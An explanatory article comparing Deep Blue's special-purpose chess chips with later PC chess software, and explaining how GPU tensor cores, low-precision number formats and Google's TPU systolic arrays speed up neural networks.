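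### How much depth does speed buy?

If every extra ply multiplies the work by six, a machine that is *S* times as fast can search

log *S* / log 6

plies deeper in the same time. A thousandfold speed-up, which Hsu had wanted to try on a Belle-class machine, therefore buys about 3.9 plies. Doubling the speed always buys about 0.4 plies, whether the machine was slow or fast to begin with.

The formula fits the machines fairly well. Adding the 3.7 plies in the table to Belle's eight gives 11.7, and Campbell and colleagues report that Deep Blue's three-minute searches covered all moves to an average depth of 12.2 plies. Deep Blue could have searched about two plies deeper if it hadn't also spent time on search extensions.

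The effect of an extra ply on playing strength is harder to measure. Thompson estimated it by having versions of Belle that searched to different depths play each other. Each ply added about 200 rating points at first, but the gains became much smaller beyond eight plies. If all chess machines had followed this pattern, building faster ones would soon have brought little benefit.

Deep Thought and HiTech played well above the level that Thompson's results predicted for their speed. Hsu and colleagues weren't sure why, but they suggested that Belle's design might not have suited deeper searches, which may need different chess knowledge in the evaluation function. Newer programs also searched more selectively than Belle. So speed alone doesn't explain these machines' results, and 200 points per ply is only a rough guide.

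### Why Deep Blue ran well below its maximum speed

The 480 chips in the 1997 machine could together search a theoretical maximum of about one billion positions a second. Hsu gives a sustained speed of 200 million. Campbell and colleagues measured an average of 126 million during the match, counting only searches longer than a minute.

The last two figures differ partly because Deep Blue's search speed depended on the position. It typically searched close to 200 million positions a second in quiet positions, but only about 100 million in those with long forcing sequences. Its highest sustained speed in the match was 330 million positions a second.

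The theoretical maximum assumes that every chip is always searching, but chips sometimes had to wait for the software to give them work. On average during the match, the chips did only about an eighth of the work they could have done.

Hsu says that more work on the software could have made the system two to four times as fast, but the team chose to improve its chess knowledge instead. The extra speed would have let the system search 0.4 to 0.8 plies deeper. Even keeping every chip constantly busy would have added only about 1.2 plies.

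In 1995, Hsu and colleagues expected to build a machine with up to 1,024 chips and an effective speed of around one billion positions a second. The machine that beat Kasparov had fewer than half as many chips and reached about an eighth of that speed.

### The slowed chip against PC programs

The faulty chip that Hsu tested in early 1997 is some evidence that the hardware added more than speed. While searching only about as fast as the best PC program, it won all ten games it played against two of the top commercial programs.

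From this, Hsu concluded with about 95 percent confidence that the slowed chip was at least 200 points stronger than the PC programs. A player exactly 200 points stronger scores 76 percent on average, so the chance of winning ten games in a row is at most 0.76¹⁰, or about 6 percent, and lower if some games are likely to end in draws.

The chip searched no more positions than its opponents, so it most likely won because of its evaluation function, which could include far more chess features than a PC program's without slowing the search. Hsu examined the games and found support for this explanation, since the chip repeatedly exploited serious weaknesses in the PC programs' positional play.

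The test doesn't isolate the evaluation function, though. The chip worked with a general-purpose processor, and the selective search in that processor's software may have added some of the strength. Ten games against two opponents is also a small sample, and if both programs had the same weakness, one good idea on the chip could explain most of the wins.

The team played another 30 games against commercial programs, using either one chip or Deep Blue Jr., a smaller version of Deep Blue with several chips on one workstation. Over all 40 games, the chess chips scored 95 percent, which corresponds to a lead of 300 to 500 rating points, depending on the formula. Hsu didn't treat this as a measure of real playing strength, because so many of the wins came from the same weaknesses.

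Results against people were less one-sided. Deep Blue Jr. scored better than three to one against the grandmasters who worked on the project, which suggests a rating of more than 2700. The full machine's performance against Kasparov corresponds to a rating of about 2875, but Hsu warns that six games are too few to take this number seriously.

### What nobody could change on the chip

The team could use software to adjust the value of each feature in the evaluation function, but could not add a feature to a finished chip. Campbell and colleagues say they had to do without a missing feature or imitate it with the ones they had. They also found it hard to choose good values for 8,000 features.

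The Deep Thought 2 team had already found that working around a missing hardware feature could be awkward. The machine's hardware couldn't recognise endings in which each side has one bishop and the two move on squares of different colours. These endings are often drawn even if one side has an extra pawn or two, so a machine that doesn't recognise them may misjudge a drawn position as a win. The team added a software correction for this and similar problems. It slowed the system down and caused errors where the software search handed over to the hardware, but the team kept it because the missing knowledge was so important.

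The Deep Blue chip also had no transposition table, so it had to search a position again whenever a different order of moves led to it. Deep Blue's software had one for the upper part of the search, which reduced the repeated work.

A third limitation concerned null-move pruning, which became one of the most useful shortcuts in chess software. The program skips a player's turn, which the rules of chess don't allow, and does a shallower search of what follows. If that player still does well enough, a real move almost certainly would too, so the program doesn't do the full search. The shortcut can fail in endgames where every legal move makes the position worse.

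Campbell and colleagues considered null-move pruning but didn't think the early research was convincing enough to justify building it into the hardware. This was reasonable at the time, but a PC programmer who made the same decision could reverse it a year later with a few lines of code.

The chip had a connection for an external FPGA, which could have got around some of these limits by supplying a transposition table, extra evaluation features, null-move pruning and more complicated search control. Its designers ran out of time and never used the connection.

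Time was short partly because the first Deep Blue chip took three years to design. It arrived in September 1995 with several problems, and the corrected version came in January 1996, a month before the first Kasparov match. The software was much easier to improve. The team rewrote the search for Deep Thought 2, revised it several times and then used it as the starting point for Deep Blue.

That software used a sophisticated credit system to decide which lines to search more deeply. A line gained credit each time one side made a threat and the other had only one good answer. The program used this credit only after several such pairs of moves had occurred in the same line, because a single forced reply is usually easy to search anyway. It kept separate credit for each player so that lines in which both were making forced moves wouldn't make the search grow out of control.

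### Hydra

Hydra avoided some of the rigidity of Deep Blue by using FPGAs. It was a cluster of PC processors, each with an FPGA card to speed up the chess calculations. ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra the execution continues* describes a 32-processor system that searched 200 million moves a second. The organisers' announcement on Chess Scotland gives the same speed but lists 64 processors.

In June 2005, Hydra played six games in London against Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world. Adams drew one game and lost the other five, as ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005) reports. No earlier chess machine had beaten such a strong player so heavily in a match.

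However, Hydra was only slightly better than the best PC programs. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it finished behind the PC program Shredder in a 2004 tournament, beat Shredder 5½–2½ in a match that August, and finished half a point ahead of it in a 2005 tournament. IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* mentions another event where Hydra and the PC program Fritz each scored 3½ out of 4. During the week of the Adams match, a free version of Fritz drew an exhibition game with Rustam Kasimdzhanov, the champion of Uzbekistan.

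FPGA circuits could be corrected, but every change still took more effort than editing a program, and the owners had to pay for a cluster with special cards. Hydra's sponsors eventually ended the project. Christopher Lutz, who had worked on Hydra's opening book (its store of prepared opening moves), announced the end in 2009.

### How PC programs caught up

In late 2006, Deep Fritz beat world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 on a PC with two dual-core processors. One of its two wins came after Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move, so the score somewhat overstates the program's strength. The PC searched about eight million positions a second, one sixteenth of Deep Blue's average, but reached a depth of 17 or 18 plies in the middle of the game.

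Deep Blue's kind of search would have had to cover 1.7 trillion positions a second to reach 17.5 plies. At a factor of six per ply, going from 12.2 plies to 17.5 multiplies the work by about 13,000.

The two depths aren't quite comparable, because Deep Fritz left out or shortened many lines that Deep Blue searched in full. According to Coding Horror's *Chess*, Deep Fritz saved time by concentrating on the strongest moves. Such a search can miss a surprising move, but searching several plies deeper is usually worth that risk.

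Besides null-move pruning, programs could save time by searching moves near the end of the list less deeply. If the program has ordered the moves well, the later ones are probably bad, so it searches them shallowly first and repeats the search at full depth only if a move turns out better than expected. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) already lists reductions and probabilistic cutoffs of this sort among the standard improvements to game search. Programmers could test them one at a time and remove any that weakened the program.

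Another date for the change is 2006, when version 1.2 of the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* compares this with Kasparov's rating of 2851 and takes 2006 as the year computers passed the best human rating. The association rates programs on ordinary PCs, so Deep Blue isn't on the list.

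These dates suggest that special hardware gave machines world-champion strength about nine years before PCs had it. The lead was shorter if Deep Blue was a little weaker than Kasparov in 1997, and a six-game match is too short to rule that out.

Processor speeds improved over the same period, but PCs played better chess than Deep Blue before they could search as many positions a second. One core of an Athlon 64, a PC processor from the mid-2000s, searches 777,000 positions a second with the program Stockfish 8, less than a hundredth of Deep Blue's average. Even a 16-core desktop processor from 2021 reaches only 71 million. Programs count positions in slightly different ways, but this can hardly explain the Athlon's deficit.

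### Modern software on old computers

Michael Hippke, writing on the forum LessWrong, tested how well the computers of the 1990s could have played chess with later software. His first experiment, in 2020, used Stockfish 8, a 2016 program without a neural network. He estimated that it would have reached Kasparov's level on a 100-megahertz 486 processor, available in 1994.

He repeated the experiment more carefully in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). He started from a published rating of 3302 for Stockfish 8 on the Athlon with an average of 22.5 seconds per move, enough time to search about 17.5 million positions. He then had Stockfish play a copy of itself that had half the time, and kept halving the time for each new pair of copies until the slowest searched only about 4,000 positions per move. He added up the rating differences to get a rating for each speed.

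Stockfish lost only 14 points from the first halving but 335 from the last. At high speeds it already finds most of the important moves, so extra time makes little difference, while at very low speeds it misses simple tactics.

Hippke also collected benchmarks of Stockfish 8 on old computers. Combining them with his ratings gives the following estimates for play at 22.5 seconds per move. The last three ratings are interpolated between his results:

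| Computer | Positions per second | Positions per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athlon 64 X2, one core | 777,000 | 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 500-megahertz Pentium III (1999) | 127,000 | 2.9 million | about 3250 |
| 75-megahertz Pentium (1995) | 6,200 | 140,000 | about 2980 |
| 33-megahertz 386 (1989) | 1,000 | 22,500 | about 2550 |

Hippke concluded that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a good 1997 PC, while actual PC programs did not reach it until about 2006. The table suggests that a 1995 PC would have been enough, but he says that matching speeds to years could be wrong by a factor of a few, so either date is possible. With either date, better software could have done on one ordinary processor what IBM did with 480 chess chips.

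One reason to be careful with these ratings is that they come from games between computers, so a computer rating of 2850 may not mean the same strength against people as Kasparov's 2850. Another is that Hippke didn't run the matches on old machines. Many of those had less memory than his experiment used, and the oldest processors could run Stockfish 8 only after it was recompiled for a smaller set of instructions.

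Other errors probably work in the opposite direction, making the slowed Stockfish look weaker in the table than it is. Stockfish's programmers never optimised it for a 386 or an early Pentium, and Hippke thinks that doing so might make it a few times faster. Matches between versions of the same program also tend to exaggerate rating differences. Stockfish 13 is 631 points ahead of Stockfish 3 in the developers' own tests, but only 379 points ahead on a rating list that includes many other programs. Hippke's repeated halvings probably exaggerate the rating loss in the same way.

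### Old software on new computers

The opposite experiment shows how much an unchanged program gains from faster processors. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) first compares Stockfish 3 (2013) with Stockfish 13 (2021). Good desktop processors became about eight times as fast over those eight years. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing time as Stockfish 13 to play equally well, so the newer software improved play more than the newer processor did.

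Stockfish 3 gained 189 rating points from an eightfold speed-up. This is 30 or 50 percent of the total improvement, depending on which of the two rating differences one uses, and the rest came from software. All the games had time limits of 30 seconds or less, and the result might differ in longer games. Stockfish 13 also uses a small neural network to evaluate positions, so its advantage isn't only due to better search.

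Hippke then tried Rebel 6, one of the leading PC programs of the 1990s, against Stockfish 13 on a modern server. In 1,911 games, Rebel drew 18 and lost the rest. From these results he calculated that Rebel was 941 points weaker than Stockfish, with an uncertainty of 63, and had a rating of 2689 on the new hardware. Its rating on a 90-megahertz Pentium had been 2415, so Rebel gained only 274 points from searching about 200 times as many positions per move.

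Stockfish 13 on the server was 1,215 points stronger than Rebel on the Pentium. Hippke attributed 23 percent of the gain to hardware and 77 percent to software. He didn't think this split was a general rule, because each further increase in speed adds fewer points, so hardware's share looks smaller over longer periods. He estimated that share at about 50 percent over ten years and 22 percent over 25.

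### Dividing the credit between software and processors

The split also depends on the order in which one counts the two improvements. Hippke's results are enough to show this for Rebel 6 and Stockfish 8. The figure for Stockfish 8 at the slower speed is again interpolated:

| Program | 90,000 positions per move | 17.5 million positions per move |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 2689 |
| Stockfish 8 | about 2870 | 3302 |

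The total improvement from the top left to the bottom right is 887 points. If the faster computer comes first, it adds 274 points and the new program adds 613, so hardware accounts for 31 percent of the gain. If the new program comes first, it adds 455 points and the faster computer adds 432, so hardware accounts for 49 percent.

Both calculations are correct. The new program gains more from a fast computer than the old one does, and that extra gain requires both the new program and the fast computer. The exact percentages are less reliable, because the ratings come from different lists and Rebel and Stockfish do different amounts of work per position searched.

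Measuring computing time instead of ratings, Hippke found that Rebel 6 needed about 800 times as long as Stockfish 13 to play equally well, while the hardware he compared differed by a factor of about 200. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, hardware accounts for about 44 percent of the combined gain and software for 56 percent. Hardware's share ranges from 23 to 49 percent across these comparisons, which supports a large role for software but not a precise share.

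Some of the software improvement also depended on faster processors. Stockfish's developers test a change by playing thousands of fast games between the old and new versions, because a useful change may add only a few rating points. A programmer in 1997 could have written null-move pruning or a better evaluation function, but would have needed far longer to find out which of hundreds of small changes made the program stronger.

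## What does a GPU's matrix instruction do, and why does it suit neural networks?

A single GPU matrix instruction does thousands of multiplications and additions, or about a million on recent chips. This suits an ordinary neural-network layer, which multiplies its inputs by learned numbers and adds up the products. The programmer knows all of these steps before the program starts. A layer also has far fewer shortcuts than a chess search. Chess programs overtook chess chips partly because programmers kept finding positions that the search could skip.

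### A layer is a matrix multiplication

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. In a basic layer, each artificial neuron multiplies every input by a weight, a number the network learned in training, and adds up the products.

Suppose a layer has three inputs and two neurons. The first neuron has the weights 1, 0 and 2, and the second has −2, 1 and 0. If the inputs are 2, 1 and 3, the first neuron outputs 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 2 = 8, and the second outputs 2 × (−2) + 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = −3. Networks usually process many sets of inputs together, such as several pictures or all the words in a question. Here is the same layer with a second set:

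| Inputs | Neuron 1 (weights 1, 0, 2) | Neuron 2 (weights −2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | 8 | −3 |
| 1, 4, 2 | 5 | 2 |

This is a matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Here, a 2 × 3 matrix of inputs times a 3 × 2 matrix of weights gives a 2 × 2 matrix of outputs. Each output takes three multiply-accumulate steps, in which the computer multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. The layer has four outputs, so it takes 12 steps. In general, multiplying an *M* × *K* matrix by a *K* × *N* matrix takes *M* × *N* × *K* steps.

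The layer then usually applies a simple function to each output, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, which would turn the −3 into 0. In a large layer this is a tiny part of the work. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons that processes 1,024 words at once needs 17 billion multiply-accumulates but applies the function only 4.2 million times, once for every 4,096 multiply-accumulates. Language models also have attention layers, which relate each word to the others. Most of the arithmetic in these layers is matrix multiplication too, but they also need exponentials, which tensor cores don't compute.

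In the layer described above, no result changes what the program does next, unlike in alpha-beta search. The programmer can therefore plan in advance when to load each number. The chip can also work on thousands of outputs at once, because no output depends on another in the same layer.

### How a GPU shares an instruction among 32 threads

A GPU consists of many similar processors, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors (SMs). The B200, a data-centre chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has 148 of them. Each SM runs many threads at once. A thread is one run through the program with its own registers, so a thousand threads can apply the same program to a thousand different numbers.

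The hardware handles threads in groups of 32, called warps. It fetches and decodes an instruction once for the whole warp, and each thread carries it out on its own data. An ordinary multiply-accumulate instruction therefore does 32 multiply-accumulates.

Warps are inefficient when their threads need to do different things. If a program branches on whether a number is negative, and only 10 of the 32 threads have a negative number, the warp runs both branches in turn, with some threads idle in each. Matrix multiplication has almost no such branches, unlike chess search, which has many.

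Even in matrix multiplication, ordinary instructions move a lot of data for little arithmetic. For each multiply-accumulate, a thread reads three numbers from its registers (the two to multiply and the running sum) and writes one back.

### One instruction for a whole tile

A matrix instruction computes

D = A × B + C

where all four are small matrices, or tiles, cut from larger ones. The circuit that does this on an Nvidia GPU is a tensor core.

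Programmers describe the size of the operation with three numbers. In a 16 × 8 × 16 instruction, A has 16 rows and 16 columns, while B, C and D each have 16 rows and 8 columns. D has 128 entries, each of which takes 16 multiply-accumulates, so the instruction does 2,048 in total. A warp would need 64 ordinary instructions to do the same work.

The matrix instruction also greatly reduces register traffic. Those 64 ordinary instructions would read 6,144 numbers from registers and write 2,048, while the matrix instruction needs to read only the 512 numbers in A, B and C and write the 128 in D. Each number in A contributes to eight results and each number in B to 16, so the circuit can read a number once and send it to several multipliers.

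A kernel, a GPU program for one operation, covers a large layer by repeating the instruction. Suppose it is computing a block of outputs for 128 words and 256 neurons. The tensor core first multiplies the first 16 inputs for each word by the matching 16 weights for each neuron. MLC's *Blackwell Tensor Core* explains that the first instruction overwrites any earlier results, and each later one adds to the new ones. With 4,096 inputs per word, the block takes 256 instructions.

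Later GPUs have much larger matrix instructions. *Tensor Core Intrinsics*, a reverse-engineering site, lists the 16 × 8 × 16 shape for Nvidia's Ampere chips. The Hopper and Blackwell shapes come from *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025). The last column shows how many instructions are needed for the 17 billion steps of the large layer above.

| Instruction | Size | Multiply-accumulates | Instructions for the layer |
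|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary warp instruction | – | 32 | 537 million |
| Ampere matrix instruction | 16 × 8 × 16 | 2,048 | 8.4 million |
| Largest on Hopper | 64 × 256 × 16 | 262,144 | 65,536 |
| Largest on Blackwell | 256 × 256 × 16 | 1,048,576 | 16,384 |

Four warps work together on the Hopper instruction, so each warp's share is 65,536 steps. The largest Blackwell instruction uses the tensor cores of two SMs.

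A larger instruction also takes longer. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran measured 128 clock cycles for the largest one on Hopper, or 2,048 multiply-accumulates per cycle. A smaller Hopper instruction with a quarter as many multiply-accumulates took 32 cycles, which is the same rate. Making an instruction larger reduces fetching and decoding, but speeding up the arithmetic requires more multipliers.

### How much energy goes into the instruction itself?

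Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave figures for this overhead in a 2023 keynote at Hot Chips, a conference on processor design. On a 45-nanometre process, fetching an instruction, decoding it and reading its operands uses about 30 picojoules of energy. The last column is calculated from his figures.

| Instruction | Arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead (picojoules) | Overhead as share of total |
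|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-accumulate | 1.5 | 30 | 95% |
| Four 16-bit products added together | 6 | 30 | 83% |
| 16-bit matrix instruction | 110 | 30 | 21% |
| 8-bit integer matrix instruction | 160 | 30 | 16% |

If the 16-bit matrix instruction multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices, it uses 140 picojoules to do 64 multiply-accumulates, or about 2.2 picojoules each. Doing them one at a time would take 31.5 picojoules each, about 14 times as much.

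A chip with no instructions could therefore save at most about a fifth of the energy in the third row. This is a strong argument for adding matrix instructions to a programmable chip instead of building a new chip for each network. The larger instructions on Hopper and Blackwell should reduce the overhead further, though Dally's table doesn't include them. The table also leaves out the much larger amount of energy used to read numbers from off-chip memory, which chips with the weights fixed in their wiring are designed to avoid as well.

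### From Volta to Rubin

Nvidia introduced tensor cores in 2017 with its Volta generation. The feature table in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) shows none in the five generations before Volta. Since 2017, Nvidia has repeatedly changed how programs use the cores.

| Generation | Threads that issue the instruction | Where A and B are | Where the results go | New floating-point formats |
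|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta, 2017 | One warp (32) | Registers | Registers | 16-bit |
| Ampere, 2020 | One warp (32) | Registers | Registers | BF16, TF32, 64-bit |
| Hopper, 2022 | Four warps (128) | B in shared memory, A there or in registers | Registers | 8-bit |
| Blackwell, 2024 | One thread | B in shared memory, A there or in tensor memory | Tensor memory | 6-bit and 4-bit |

Shared memory is a small, fast memory on each SM that several warps can use. Hopper's tensor cores can read both inputs directly from it, so threads no longer have to copy the inputs into registers first.

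The results still filled a lot of registers on Hopper. The largest instruction produces a 64 × 256 tile, or 16,384 numbers. If these are 32-bit numbers divided among 128 threads, each thread needs 128 of its maximum 255 registers to hold them, which leaves little room for a larger tile.

Blackwell solved this with tensor memory, a separate store for the tensor cores. Each SM has 256 kilobytes of it, in 128 rows and 512 columns of 32-bit cells. A 128 × 256 tile of results takes up half of that. For a tile with 256 rows, two neighbouring SMs each hold half the results. They can also share the weights, each loading half from the GPU's main memory.

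Sharing matters because the tensor cores can calculate faster than shared memory can supply their inputs. *Dissecting Nvidia Blackwell* (Chen and Patel, 2026) gives an example with 16-bit numbers and a 128 × 64 × 16 instruction. The two inputs take up 6,144 bytes, and shared memory delivers 128 bytes per cycle, so reading them takes 48 cycles, while the arithmetic takes only 32. For a 128 × 128 × 16 instruction, both take 64 cycles, and with wider tiles the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. Two SMs that split the weights between them each have less to read, so they can run narrower tiles at full speed.

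On Blackwell, a single thread issues the instruction for all the others and then continues the program. Meanwhile, other warps can load the next tiles, much as Deep Blue's processors prepared new work while the chess chips searched. The kernel has to wait for a completion signal before it reads the results. Otherwise, MLC warns, it might read sums that the tensor core is still updating.

Rubin, the newest generation, went on sale in the summer of 2026. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reported the first shipments in August. According to NVIDIA, a Rubin GPU has 224 SMs with four tensor cores each, and each tensor core processes twice as much of the *K* dimension per cycle as one on Blackwell. A kernel that took four rounds to finish a tile on Blackwell therefore takes two on Rubin.

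### What programmers have to rewrite

Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can't run each other's matrix instructions. NVIDIA's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 8.8*, the manual for the company's low-level GPU language, includes features that work only on one chip or one family of chips. Programs that use Ampere's older instruction still run on later GPUs but can't reach full speed.

To move a Hopper kernel to Blackwell, a programmer has to change the name of the instruction, reserve space in tensor memory, arrange the results there and coordinate the threads differently. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran list this rewriting among the drawbacks of the design.

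Most AI researchers never do this work, because they call libraries that contain kernels for each chip. But they have to wait until those libraries are optimised for new chips. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) tested two machines with identical B300 chips, a later version of Blackwell. A language model with eight billion weights took 2.1 times as long to produce its first word on one machine as on the other. They traced the difference to the software that ran the model on the slower machine, a development version that was less well optimised for the new chip.

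Matrix instructions have a milder version of the problem with Deep Blue's chips, because they fix the size of the tiles, the number formats and the path the data takes. Programmers can still change the number of layers, the weights and the order of operations, but a new chip can make months of work on fast kernels obsolete.

### Number formats down to four bits

Tensor cores have also become faster by using less precise numbers. Numbers with half as many bits take half the memory and half the time to move. They need much smaller multipliers, so more multipliers fit on a chip.

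A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size, and a fraction that adds precision. The original 16-bit format, FP16, has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. BF16 also has 16 bits but uses eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction, so it covers a much wider range with less precision. The 8-bit format, FP8, has two versions, one with more exponent bits and one with more fraction bits.

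The 4-bit format on Blackwell, FP4, has two exponent bits and one fraction bit. It can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. The earlier Turing and Ampere generations already had matrix instructions for 4-bit integers.

So few values would represent a layer poorly if all its weights shared one scale, so Blackwell stores a scale factor for each small block of numbers. Suppose a block contains the weights 0.11, −0.32, 0.05 and 0.60, and the scale is 0.1. Dividing by the scale gives 1.1, −3.2, 0.5 and 6.0, which round to 1, −3, 0.5 and 6. The tensor core multiplies these by the scale to get 0.1, −0.3, 0.05 and 0.6, which differ from the original weights by at most 0.02.

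NVIDIA's *Blackwell SM100 GEMMs* describes two versions of this method. MXFP4 has one scale factor for every 32 numbers, and each scale is a power of two. NVFP4 has one for every 16 numbers, and its scales can vary in finer steps. Each scale takes up eight bits, which raises the storage per number from 4 bits to 4.25 in MXFP4 and 4.5 in NVFP4. The matrix instruction applies the scales itself, and Chen and Patel found that this hardly affects its speed.

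Kernels usually keep the running sum in 32 bits even when the inputs have only 16, 8 or 4. Each sum may contain thousands of products, and rounding it to a short format after every addition would soon cause large errors.

### What lower precision costs

Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran measured the loss of accuracy on two language models, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 7 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely options.

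| Model | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 6.82 | 6.95 (+1.9%) | 7.38 (+8.2%) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 5.94 | 6.08 (+2.4%) | 6.48 (+9.1%) |

These models lost very little quality at eight bits and about four times as much at four bits. Both models come from the same company, and perplexity doesn't measure how much worse a model becomes at a task such as writing code. Within a model, some layers work well with four bits and others need eight, so developers have to choose the format for each layer.

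The 4-bit matrix instruction is four times as fast as the 16-bit one, but the models sped up by less than that. The paper's results table shows FP4 processing twice as much text per second as FP16 on Mistral-7B and 2.5 times as much on Mixtral, though the paper's text gives 2.5 and 2.69 for the same comparisons. In this test, only the weights had four bits, while the numbers passing between layers had eight. NVIDIA lists instructions that mix 4-bit and 8-bit numbers at the same speed as 8-bit ones, so any gain over FP8 probably came from moving less data.

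Zand and colleagues got a similar result with a model of 70 billion weights on eight B200 chips. FP8 was only 34 to 36 percent faster than FP16, although its peak speed is twice as high. But BF16 was slightly faster than FP8 and 38 percent faster than FP16, even though the two 16-bit formats have the same peak speed. They concluded that the software was using a less efficient method for FP16, so most of FP8's apparent advantage did not come from the number format.

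Designing a chip for low-precision arithmetic can also make it slower at other work. Zand and colleagues cite official specifications that put the B200 at about 37 trillion 64-bit operations a second and the newer B300 at 1.25 trillion. In their test of Quantum ESPRESSO, a physics program that needs 64-bit numbers, the main calculation ran 16 times slower on the B300 than on the B200.

GPU makers can cut back the hardware for a number format even after neural networks have made it popular. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists only 250 trillion operations a second for 8-bit integers on Rubin, about a sixteenth of the speed that Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran measured on the B200. Developers who had converted a model to 8-bit integers would need to convert it again, to another format, to get the new chip's full speed.

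### How fast are the tensor cores in practice?

Chip makers count a multiply-accumulate as two operations. The table shows the matrix multiplication speeds that Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran measured on the B200 and the peak speeds Nvidia advertises, both in trillions of operations a second.

| Format | Measured | Advertised | Measured as share of advertised |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1,930 | 2,250 | 86% |
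| FP8 | 3,851 | 4,500 | 86% |
| FP4 | 7,700 | 9,000 | 86% |

The paper itself reports about 96 percent of peak because it uses a lower FP16 peak of around 2,000 trillion, calculated from the number of SMs and the clock speed.

Some of the paper's other results can't be right. It reports 1,515 trillion FP16 operations a second for the H200, a Hopper chip with an advertised peak of about 1,000 trillion, so its conclusion that the B200 is only 27 percent faster isn't reliable. Nvidia documents Blackwell's FP16 instruction as twice as fast as Hopper's. The paper also reports 6-bit arithmetic running a third faster than 8-bit, while Nvidia lists both at the same speed.

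Published timings of single instructions on Blackwell also disagree. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran report that an instruction takes about 11 cycles at every size, including 256 × 256 × 16, while Chen and Patel found that larger instructions take longer. A 256 × 256 × 16 instruction performs about a million multiply-accumulates, and finishing them in 11 cycles would be about 11 times as fast as two SMs can work. The 11 cycles may be the time needed to issue the instruction, since the thread doesn't wait for the result.

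Chen and Patel's measurements support the high speeds in the table. With 128 rows per SM, the B200 came close to its peak in every format. Tiles with 64 rows reached at most half the peak because they use only half the circuit. In these tests, hundreds of instructions were waiting or running at a time, but real kernels usually have one to four. With four, the B200 reached 78 to 80 percent of its peak, or roughly 1,800 trillion FP16 operations a second.

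Complete kernels are even slower, because they also do work that isn't matrix multiplication. In *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), a 4-bit attention kernel sustained about 3,000 trillion operations a second on Blackwell chips, about 40% of the 7,700 trillion in the table.

The tensor cores on a B200 are 32 times as fast at FP16 matrix operations as the chip's ordinary arithmetic units are at 32-bit operations. Chen and Patel give 8,192 FP16 matrix operations per cycle for each SM. The SM's 128 ordinary 32-bit units can do 256 operations per cycle. For Rubin, Tom's Hardware lists 4,000 trillion operations a second for FP16 and 130 trillion for ordinary 32-bit numbers, a factor of 31.

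Both ratios come from the chips' designs, not from timing the two methods side by side. They also combine the effect of the matrix operations with the effect of using shorter numbers. Rubin performs 2,000 trillion operations per second in TF32, a format with the range of 32-bit numbers but only ten fraction bits, which is 15 times the ordinary rate. With 4-bit numbers it performs 35,000 trillion, about 270 times the ordinary rate. Nvidia's headline figure of 50,000 trillion also assumes that the chip can skip some of the zeros in the data.

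### Google's systolic array

Google built its whole TPU chip around one very large matrix multiplier, whereas a GPU adds matrix circuits to a general parallel processor. The multiplier is a systolic array, a grid of multiply-accumulate cells that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. It is called systolic because data moves through the grid in a regular rhythm, like blood pumped by a heart.

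The small layer from earlier would need three rows of cells, one for each input, and two columns, one for each neuron. Each cell holds one weight. Inputs move from left to right and running sums move down. With the inputs 2, 1 and 3, the array works like this:

1. The 2 enters the top-left cell, which holds the weight 1. The cell sends the sum 2 down and passes the input to the right.
2. The second input, 1, enters the middle-left cell, which holds 0, so the first sum stays at 2. At the same time, the top-right cell multiplies the 2 by its weight of −2 and starts the second sum at −4.
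3. The third input, 3, enters the bottom-left cell, which holds 2. The first sum becomes 2 + 6 = 8 and leaves the array. The middle-right cell adds 1 × 1 to the second sum, which is now −3.
4. The bottom-right cell holds 0, so the second sum leaves as −3.

The second set of inputs follows one cycle behind the first, so in a long calculation almost every cell is busy in every cycle. The array reads each input from memory once and uses it in every column. The sums never go back to a register between steps.

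Jouppi and colleagues described the first TPU in their 2017 paper *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. Its array had 256 × 256 cells for 8-bit numbers. At 700 megahertz, these 65,536 cells could do 92 trillion operations a second. One instruction could multiply many rows of inputs by a full array of weights. With 1,024 rows, that is 67 million multiply-accumulates, 64 times as many as in the largest Blackwell instruction. The large layer above would need only 256 of these TPU instructions.

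On Google's own networks, the TPU was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as a GPU or CPU of its time, and it did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. The first TPU could only run finished networks, not train them. The GPU in the comparison was Nvidia's K80, which had no tensor cores. Both it and the CPU were at a disadvantage because Google's services needed answers within a few milliseconds. The figures show how much specialised hardware could gain over the general-purpose chips of the time, but they don't apply to later GPUs such as Volta, which came out in the same year as the paper.

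Later TPUs can also train networks. Google introduced the seventh generation, Ironwood, in 2025, and it still uses systolic arrays of 256 × 256 cells. Google gives its peak speed as 4,614 trillion 8-bit floating-point operations a second, about 50 times that of the first TPU and within 3 percent of the B200's advertised 4,500 trillion. The GPU has therefore caught up with the more specialised chip in peak speed, though the two may still differ in cost and energy use.

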